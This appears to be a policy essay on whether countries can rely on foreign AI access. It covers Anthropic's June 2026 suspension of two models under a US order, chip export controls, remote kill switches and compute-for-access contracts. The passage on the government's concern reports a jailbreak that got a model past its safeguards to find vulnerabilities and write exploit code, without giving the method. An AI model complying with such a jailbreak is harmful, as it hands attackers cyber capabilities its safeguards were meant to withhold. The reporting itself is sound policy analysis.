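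AI companies have also withheld services without a sanctions listing. OpenAI never offered its API in China, but many Chinese developers used it through intermediaries or virtual private networks. In June 2024 OpenAI emailed them to say it would block traffic from unsupported regions starting on 9 July, which gave them about two weeks to find an alternative.

Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, offered the developers discounts or help with switching. Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers of its Azure cloud could still use OpenAI's models in data centres outside China. Developers in a country without its own AI companies would have found the change harder. OpenAI's Chinese rivals probably gained some customers from its decision.

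In September 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions from location to ownership, barring companies controlled from unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operated. The rule includes any company more than half owned, directly or through subsidiaries, by businesses headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. It also feared that they would use its models to help China's military or to train competing models. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

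A rule that restricts access based on a customer's ownership can affect countries that the provider is willing to serve. A hospital group in Singapore could lose access because a Chinese company had bought 51 per cent of it, even if its staff, patients and computers stayed there. A guarantee that named Singapore as the recipient might not protect the hospitals unless it also covered foreign-owned companies operating there. American or European officials could object that this broader guarantee might let Chinese companies use Singapore to get around the restrictions.

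In September 2025 Microsoft also disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's defence ministry, after finding evidence that supported parts of a Guardian report about surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft (2025) said it wanted to make sure nobody used its services for mass surveillance of civilians. It discussed the decision with the ministry and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Microsoft acted under its own terms of service, not on an order from the US government, a close ally of Israel.

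## The June 2026 US order that shut off two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its newest and most capable models. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, including Americans, and restored them on 1 July. Anthropic was responding to a government order, whereas Microsoft was enforcing its own rules when it disabled services for Israel's defence ministry nine months earlier.

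*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

### Restricted access from April

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on a simulated 32-step network attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

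Anthropic gave only about fifty organisations access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses before attackers did. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, Anthropic then proposed expanding the group to 120, but the White House blocked this, citing national security and the availability of computing power. At that point no company from outside the United States had publicly joined.

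Germany's central bank called for European access to Mythos, while the Swiss financial regulator warned that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a "systemic risk". Tan Kiat How, a minister in Singapore, told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access to Mythos and should not count on early access to every frontier model. These countries had not been cut off, because they had never had the model, so a guarantee that covered only models already in service would not have helped them.

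### The executive order and the launch

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security risks of advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before a wider release. The order expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* doubted that the order would change much, since most leading developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models. On 8 June a writer for Just Security, a law and policy site, wrote that the courts would soon stop a compulsory permit system unless a statute authorised it.

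Trump also signed a memorandum on military AI that week. TNW's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the memorandum forbids commercial vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying AI systems that American forces depend on unless the government agrees first. Foreign customers would soon want a similar assurance from the United States.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. On 10 June a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

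### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter barred access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It cited national-security authorities but did not explain the specific concern.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter referred to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for RUSI, a London defence think tank. That phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control such technologies. Because export controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States, the order could cover a foreign engineer at Anthropic's offices.

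Export-control law gives the Commerce Department no comparable power to stop Americans at home from using an American product. If officials wanted the models offline altogether, an order about foreigners may have been their quickest option. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, an essay from late June, suggests in a footnote that Commerce's main goal may have been to get Anthropic to withdraw the models, in which case the harm to foreign users was incidental.

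### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship, so a French engineer in Chicago may look just like an American colleague.

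Many people also use a model through another company's software. When an employee types a question into a bank's internal tool, the AI provider sees the bank's account and may know nothing about the employee. Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that they might have to control this indirect use too, including use by automated agents.

AI companies already block whole countries, and Anthropic could probably have blocked every country except the United States within hours. That would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic had no time to identify which users were foreigners, so it could comply only by shutting off everyone.

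### Who lost access

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available for only three days, so few of them had probably come to depend on it. They could go back to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order did not affect. Software that switched automatically to Anthropic's newest model might have stopped working until someone changed the settings.

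Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but it was harder for them to replace. Anthropic considers it better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Partners that already had Mythos Preview may have been able to return to it, since the order named only the two newer models.

Allied institutions also lost access, reportedly including AISI, which had been evaluating the models. AISI had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. If the report is right, the order cut off one of the few outside bodies with experience of the safeguards that worried the US government.

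### The government's concern and Anthropic's objection

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, had found a method that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that the method gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Thousands of hours of testing before the launch had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, almost no developer could release a new one.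 It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

The government published little in defence of the order, but there is a reasonable case for it. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, recalls that Anthropic itself had warned that without safeguards Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage". The safeguards therefore kept the public from using one of the most capable hacking tools in existence. By 12 June officials knew of one documented way around them and a public claim of another. They could not yet tell how much further either method would go, and an attack on a hospital or a power grid, unlike a suspension, could not be reversed.

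Anthropic's own statements helped this case. *Who pulls the plug* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls it awkward for a company to present a model as exceptionally dangerous and then describe its jailbreak as trivial. Both claims could be true if the jailbreak unlocked only the model's ordinary abilities, as Anthropic's tests suggest. *Did Anthropic Ask For This?* (Gyges, 2026) goes further and argues that the company had requested such an order. A few days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should have the power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, but his proposal called for a third-party assessment first.

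*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. It attacks the administration's secrecy but allows that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done much the same.

Others suspected a political motive. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge found that the government's measures in that dispute appeared designed to punish Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cast doubt on the idea that the model had seriously frightened officials and described the order as more of the same treatment.

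The security case is much stronger for the first few days, when officials were still learning what the jailbreak could do, than for all nineteen days. Anthropic says it had reviewed the technique by the evening of 12 June, and the government could have quickly checked whether other models could reproduce the results.

### How access came back

The government restored access in stages, starting on 26 June, when it let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic was then still discussing with the government when its other Mythos partners, including the foreign ones, could regain access. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

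Anthropic had to make changes in return. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also leads to more refusals of harmless programming requests. It also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

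Foreign governments had little influence on this. European leaders met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, but Hurel reports that they did not discuss the directive. They were not party to the dispute and could offer neither side a concession that would have settled it. This was not hold-up, because Washington was not trying to extract anything from them.

### How allies reacted

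Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that prominent critics called the order an own goal that had pushed allies away, but it describes allied governments' reaction as mixed. In Britain, Key (2026) worried in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* that technology companies that build their products on American models would always be a step behind if such blocks became frequent.

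Hurel worries about countries being shut out of US models. The executive order gave the US government the first look at new models, and ten days later the letter showed that allies could lose a model overnight. She expects this to strengthen demand for home-grown AI in Europe and push other countries towards open-weight models, many of them Chinese. A policy meant to protect an American advantage could therefore spread a competitor's technology.

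A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance noted that although the incident had drawn attention to a possibly dangerous capability, the main reaction abroad was alarm that the United States had a "kill switch". Cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents received less attention. This matters for any deal that offers access in return for safety commitments, because a government that thinks mainly about dependence will treat those commitments as a concession rather than something it wants for itself. The memo draws on a workshop held on 17 June, while the models were still offline, so it may reflect opinion at its angriest.

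By September the discussion had turned to remedies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites the order as evidence that the risk to countries such as Japan, South Korea and the EU's members is real. It advises them to keep enough choice that losing one supplier does not force them into political concessions, but not to try to match the United States or stop buying American AI. They would share major expenses such as large training runs and data centres, make their systems easy to move between providers, and keep open-weight models ready in case a government restricts the proprietary ones.

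Several sovereignty projects appeared around the time of the order. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package, with an open-source software strategy and a proposed law on cloud computing and AI. A group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK said they would design Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The British government had also announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund. Plans like these take months to prepare, so the order is very unlikely to have caused them, but it gave their supporters a better argument.

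Public funding has not matched the rhetoric so far. On 30 July the Commission invited bids for up to seven very large AI data centres, backed by up to €10 billion of public funds. Brookings points out that the public commitment had shrunk since the EU launched the programme in February 2025. In Britain, according to Mishcon de Reya, no domestic model came close to Fable 5.

### GPT-5.6 and licensing in practice

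Two weeks after the letter, OpenAI was about to release its own new model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked the company to offer it only to a few government-approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it gave access to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

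OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". Cybersecurity Dive quotes one of its objections, that the process kept the best tools from "global partners who need them". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance during the preview, although the government had published no criteria and offered no appeal. The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

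The request to OpenAI weakens the theory that the June order was only about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) takes the request to show that the whole industry faced a new policy, rather than Anthropic being singled out. Both explanations could be partly true, since OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its own.

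For a foreign customer, a general policy is in some ways worse than a feud. A feud might end, and customers could avoid it by choosing a different American supplier, but a general policy makes every American supplier equally risky.

The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and kept it secret, so allies cannot plan around it. Conner argues that the framework and the June order together amount to licensing, because any developer that considers refusing a request knows what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which is not a left-leaning group, also describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval system in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), published by Lawfare in October, lists what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether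 it prevents developers from sharing those models with foreign governments.

Access for foreign governments may already be narrowing without any order. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI to test, although comparable American bodies received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that AISI had never before been denied a major model ahead of launch, and that British officials feared a protectionist turn among American AI companies. Anthropic did not explain its decision. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a week earlier, so this may have been one company's choice about one model.

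### Nineteen days as evidence

The June order broke no guarantee of access, because the United States had not given one. The closest it had come was a speech in February by Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, who told governments at a summit in India that they could buy American AI and have "sovereign models" under their own control. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* notes that neither Kratsios nor the State Department has said what would stop the United States from withdrawing the technology. The order is therefore not evidence of whether the United States would honour a formal promise, but it shows that such a promise would have to bind the Commerce Department, which can halt supply with one letter and made no exception for allies.

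A single cutoff is also poor evidence of how often cutoffs will happen or how long they will last. The loss from a cutoff depends on what the customer can use instead. Nineteen days is about 5 per cent of a year, so if access is worth 10 a year to a customer and an older model is worth 9, the customer loses about 0.05. If the fallback is worth only 1, the loss is about 0.47, or nine times as much. Most users of Fable 5 had a good substitute from the same company. A state that had given up its own AI programme and built its cyber defences around the newest model could have only a poor substitute, and would lose far more if the nineteen days fell during an attack.

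The length of this cutoff may be a poor guide to future ones for another reason. The order hurt American customers as much as foreign ones because there was no technology in place to separate the two, and this gave American companies and security experts a reason to press for its end. Greenberg Traurig has advised companies to consider controls that check the nationality of AI users, in case the government restricts other models. Once providers have such controls, they can carry out an order against foreigners without disrupting American customers, and the government will face much less pressure at home to lift it.

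## Chip exports and the suspicion of remote off-switches

The June order took effect within hours because Anthropic could switch off its own service. Chips already delivered are safer from a cutoff, as long as their maker cannot disable them remotely. In the summer of 2025, Chinese officials asked Nvidia whether its chips could be disabled this way.

### The H20 licence and its reversal

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, made the H20 for China, with performance low enough to comply with the export limits of the time. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it would need a licence to ship the chip there. Five days later, officials added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) reported in a securities filing that the government imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese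 supercomputer.

In its results for that quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales and a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and for supplies it had already agreed to buy. The prospect of such a loss to Nvidia did not deter the government.

In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company hoped to start deliveries soon. The promise came three months after the government had restricted the sales indefinitely. Chinese buyers gained from the reversal, but anyone planning a data centre for the next five years had seen the terms change twice since the spring.

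### The regulator's questions

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that some foreign-made chips might contain backdoors, meaning hidden ways for the manufacturer to control a device. It suggested using domestic chips and operating systems in jobs that involve handling secrets. The same week, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring ways to check the location of advanced chips, to keep them out of "countries of concern".

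The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia on 31 July to explain the H20 chip's security risks. Its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Xinhua (2025), the state news agency, reported the same grounds. Neither text offers evidence that the H20 contained such features.

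Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them", according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from the following week, argues that a built-in kill switch would help hackers. It cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device that gave the government a way to read messages and that researchers found to have fundamental flaws. The post compares building in a kill switch to letting a car dealer keep a remote control for the parking brake.

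Nvidia's 2025 denial is fairly credible. The company would lose a great deal if someone found a hidden switch, and some of its customers are well equipped to look for one. But Nvidia also wanted to sell the chip, and no company can prove that a processor this complicated contains nothing hidden. The denial also couldn't cover later products, because Nvidia would have to build a shutdown feature if Congress required one.

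A summons can lead to a formal cybersecurity review, though it is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, less than two months after the review began. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. In August 2025 Chinese authorities reportedly used guidance rather than a published ban to discourage companies from using the H20, especially for government work.

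### What a delivered chip keeps and what it loses

The April licence requirement did nothing to the H20s already running in Chinese data centres, but their owners would eventually have missed Nvidia's help.

| Time since cutoff | API customer | Owner of delivered chips |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Service stops | Everything keeps running |
| First months | Works with a substitute model, if it has found one | Newly discovered security flaws go unpatched, and spare parts run down |
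| One to two years | Depends on the substitute | New models may need software the owner cannot get, and fewer chips still work |
| Four years or more | Depends on the substitute | The chips still run modest models but are slow and costly by current standards |

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of a country's chips fail each year and cannot be replaced, while new chips elsewhere double in speed every two years. After four years the country still has 81 per cent of its chips, but each is only a quarter as fast as a new one. Going without newer chips does far more damage than breakdowns. Having newer chips matters most for training frontier models, and much less for a tax office that needs to keep answering routine questions.

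American law can also restrict how a chip is used after delivery. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's client note, explains that this can apply when an owner changes how it uses chips it already has. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government threatens to restrict future shipments because it can't easily take back chips that have already been delivered.

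### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

American lawmakers want location checks because smugglers have been getting restricted chips into China. The best-known proposal, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sold abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether anyone had diverted the chips.

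That need not involve the chip itself. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a definition that includes periodic inspections at the buyer's premises as well as software and hardware. The department would choose among these options. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require inspections to be random, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them.

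The bill is not yet law. Congress is considering adding it and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. On 7 December 2026, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass export-control legislation through that bill.

The toughest option in the Chip Security Act is to ping the chip. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than the speed of light, *c*, so if the exchange takes *t* seconds, the chip can be no farther away than *ct*/2. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds must be within 600 kilometres of it, so it can't be in China. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but to make it seem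 nearer, they would have to extract the key or defeat the check in some other way.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. If Foster is right, the Chinese regulator had some basis for calling the tracking technology mature, though this does not mean the H20 contained it.

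An exporter can use a ping to work out roughly where a chip is. If the reply comes from the wrong place or never comes, the exporter can investigate or refuse to sell the owner any more chips. Disabling the chip requires another mechanism that slows it down or prevents it from starting. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes a 2025 proposal from an American lawmaker that combined location checks with restrictions on starting the chip.

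If the owner disconnects the chip from the internet, a chip that only reports its location stops reporting but keeps working. One that needs an operating licence, a signed digital permission that it must periodically renew, stops working when the licence runs out. This happens whether one government issues the licence or, as in some designs, several issue it jointly.

### The same feature from the buyer's side

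An honest buyer in Malaysia might welcome a location check. The November rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because American officials feared that buyers there would pass them on to China. If a company could prove that its chips had stayed where they were sent, those officials would have one less reason to block further sales to it.

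A buyer in China gets much less out of a location check. The check would reveal the location of the buyer's computing power to a rival government, and the buyer would have to trust that the feature did nothing else. Even if that were true at first, a later update from the manufacturer might add a way to disable the chip. The owner could refuse updates but would then lose the security fixes. A promise that location checks will never become off-switches therefore depends on future American governments, much like a promise of access.

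Letting the buyer's engineers examine the mechanism would help settle the buyer's doubts, but might also teach the engineers how to defeat it. In 2025, before any design was finished, China's regulator questioned a chip that Washington had just agreed to sell, citing among its reasons American proposals intended to make exports safer.

### How quickly the terms changed

Friendly countries also had trouble predicting how many chips they could buy. The Biden administration's three-tier rule of January 2025 set quotas for Poland, Switzerland and most other countries outside a favoured group of eighteen. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May after protests from industry and allies, but did not formally remove most of the text until November 2026. Morrison Foerster describes continuing uncertainty during that period about which parts still applied. A Polish company planning a data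 centre would have faced no quota in December 2024, an upcoming one in February 2025, and none for the time being by June.

The November 2026 rule came with even less warning. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. The new licence requirement applied to Brazil, although the Stanford workshop memo had suggested in June that Brazil's energy made it a promising partner for assured access. The rule exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sale. A Malaysian company therefore needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American company could install in Malaysia without one. Malaysia may still get plenty of chips, but in data centres that American companies control, so local users would be closer to renting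 computing power than to owning it.

### The H200s waiting in Hong Kong

Washington later allowed China to buy a better chip, but Beijing kept most of the supply out. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The government collects its share as a tariff, so chips made in Taiwan pass through the United States on their way to China, which is unlikely to have reassured anyone worried about tampering.

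By July, an American official said only a "very small quantity" had been delivered, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August under Chinese import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

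Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. China's import limits may be enough to explain the halt, but Nvidia was also under heavy political pressure at home.

That pressure comes from both parties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive of risking national security for profit. Chinese buyers have little reason to expect a change of government in Washington to make their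 supply more secure.

Apart from domestic chips, their main fallback has been to rent American ones abroad. The November rule now restricts this, with a threshold equal to roughly 750 H200s in a data centre or a group of linked data centres.

### Distrust and industrial policy

China had two reasons to refuse American chips. It feared that Washington might cut off the supply or interfere with the chips, and it wanted customers for its own chipmakers, such as Huawei. These motives would lead to somewhat different rules. A government worried mainly about off-switches would keep foreign chips out of ministries, power grids and the armed forces, but might let a video-app company buy them freely. If it was trying to build a domestic chip industry, it would limit that company's purchases too, because such companies buy the most chips.

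The Ministry of State Security's July 2025 advice for posts that handle secrets fits the first motive. Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits the second better. It rationed the chip even to commercial internet companies, yet much of their allowance could apparently go to data centres abroad, where an American off-switch would work just as well. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). American officials had themselves given Beijing an argument for this in July 2025, when they said that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could help curb Huawei's growth in China.

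China's fear of a cutoff and its wish to protect its chip industry overlap, since a country that fears a cutoff needs a domestic industry to fall back on, and that industry needs customers. A guarantee of dependable supply, with proof that the chips had no off-switch, would reduce the fear but take sales away from Huawei. Beijing would probably have kept rationing H200s even if it had trusted Washington completely. Most potential recipients of an access guarantee have no chipmaker like Huawei to protect, so the risk of being cut off matters more to their decision.

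## Import contracts and company pledges

A country with no chip industry will probably get most of its AI through contracts with foreign companies. Ordinary contracts offer few guarantees. In a post on how countries should import AI, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that API access and consumer subscriptions are too unstable for a state to depend on. The suppliers are young companies that still change their prices and models often. He wants governments to negotiate longer agreements that cover their own use and set terms for businesses in their countries.

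### Overcharged, rationed or cut off

Leicht distinguishes three levels of risk, because a cheap remedy for a mild problem may do nothing against a severe one.

At the mildest level, the supplier overcharges, either by raising prices each year or by no longer providing the full-strength model. To counter this through competition, Leicht recommends that governments avoid data-centre deals that tie them to one developer's models, and that they build their software so they can switch models.

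A supplier may also ration its service. AI runs on computing power that the supplier can easily divert to its own training runs or to customers in its own country. The supplier might also hold back capacity to keep prices up, as the oil cartel OPEC does. The customer can't stockpile AI, and the supplier can always blame the cut on a shortage that the contract doesn't cover. Leicht suggests buying from data centres in several places, such as the Gulf, Norway and the customer's own territory. Building enough computing power in the customer's own territory would help more, but it would also be more expensive.

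The worst case is a cutoff. Leicht calls this a nuclear option, since it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. He still warns, "You cannot dodge this risk entirely." A country that ran its whole economy on home-built models and its own computing power would run out of money before any cutoff happened. But a country can run its most sensitive applications in its own secure data centres, and help keep a somewhat weaker AI developer in business among its close allies. For European countries, that might be the French company Mistral.

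### Compute for access

Leicht's main proposal is a contract he calls "compute for access", in which the recipient hosts a large data centre for a frontier developer in exchange for guaranteed access to the developer's models. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, recorded while Fable 5 was offline, he suggested about a gigawatt of capacity, built within one to two years. A big data centre realistically takes 18 to 24 months to build, so a country that can provide power and permits quickly has something to offer developers. Developers may also want to spread their computing power beyond the United States, where local opposition to data centres is a risk.

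Under a promise of access parity, any model the developer sold to American businesses would also go on sale in the host country. Restricted models such as Mythos 5 would be harder to obtain. Leicht expects that, to get them, the host's companies would have to meet security standards, probably set by Washington, that would cover their ties to China.

A developer with contracts and computing power in the host country would have a reason to lobby for that country's exemption if the US government considered barring foreigners from a model. Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can bring unrelated disputes into a technology agreement. His example is the British-American Technology Prosperity Deal, where he says American negotiators brought up food-safety standards in December 2025. But companies can be unreliable partners too. OpenAI backed out of its part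 of the British plans, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

Each side's risk depends heavily on who pays for the data centre. If the developer has paid, it has an expensive asset in a country whose government controls the power supply and permits, so it too is at risk of hold-up. Microsoft has said of its own European sites, "These investments aren't on wheels". If the host has paid, a cutoff leaves it with chips but no frontier model to run on them.

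The interviewer, Tom Reed, doubted that developers could protect anyone in a crisis. He cited a Wired report that Anthropic had helped prompt the June order by giving the South Korean company SK Telecom access to Mythos. Leicht replied that the order hadn't violated parity, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. That is true, but parity offers foreign customers little protection. A foreign hospital that has lost its model is no better off if American hospitals have lost it too. And if Washington did single out foreigners, the developer would have to obey, regardless of its contract.

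No existing deal included such a guarantee, according to Leicht. The United Arab Emirates had struggled to get American permission for the chips themselves and couldn't ask for much more. Norway negotiated before the need for guaranteed access became acute.

### What the exporter wants

Leicht also helped to write the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026), which makes the case to Washington for such deals. It argues that the United States has limited time to become the world's default AI supplier before China can offer a credible alternative. It also argues that companies won't achieve this alone, because they tend to choose lucrative customers over strategically important ones, and many importers can't judge what AI will be worth to them.

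The report recommends focusing on American treaty allies and on swing states in the Global South. The government would help exporters form consortia, use diplomacy to find customers and address their worries about sovereignty, and share the financial risk in countries where capital is scarce.

Both sides could benefit, but the exporter wants the contract to embed American technology, while the importer wants to be able to leave. *The Future of AI Export Deals*, an earlier post by Leicht, explains how a developer can make leaving expensive, either by writing exclusive use of its models into the contract or by supplying chips that run its own models especially well. Such a deal makes even overcharging, the mildest of Leicht's three risks, harder to avoid.

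The June order also made the American offer harder to sell. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* points out that Washington can't export the full range of American AI while refusing the most advanced models to all foreigners.

Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, reports that the Trump administration promised the Emirates continued access to American chips as long as they kept to agreed security terms. Officials called the promise "ironclad", but no law backs it. Chavez wants Washington to offer trusted partners more exact terms, starting with export deals that the government supports. Under these terms, Washington could cut off a partner only for listed reasons, such as passing chips to banned users or stealing model weights. Except in an emergency, it would first give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and services such as health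 care would keep running. Under current rules, the government can revoke an export licence without notice.

### A promise to go to court

Microsoft made its best-known pledge on 30 April 2025, when it promised to "promptly and vigorously contest", in court if necessary, any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe. *One year on*, by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), reported that the commitment was legally binding in contracts with European governments and the European Commission. A board made up only of European nationals now oversees the company's European activities.

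A company that challenges an order normally has to obey it until a judge suspends it. American judges can act within days, but they often defer to the government on national security. The June order took effect at once and lasted nineteen days, so a lawsuit might have shortened it but couldn't have prevented the first day's loss. Chavez thinks company safeguards can slow a cutoff, make it harder to hide and give the customer grounds to challenge it, but can't stop it. The consultancy Directions on Microsoft (2025) adds that a court victory helps only if the US government obeys the ruling.

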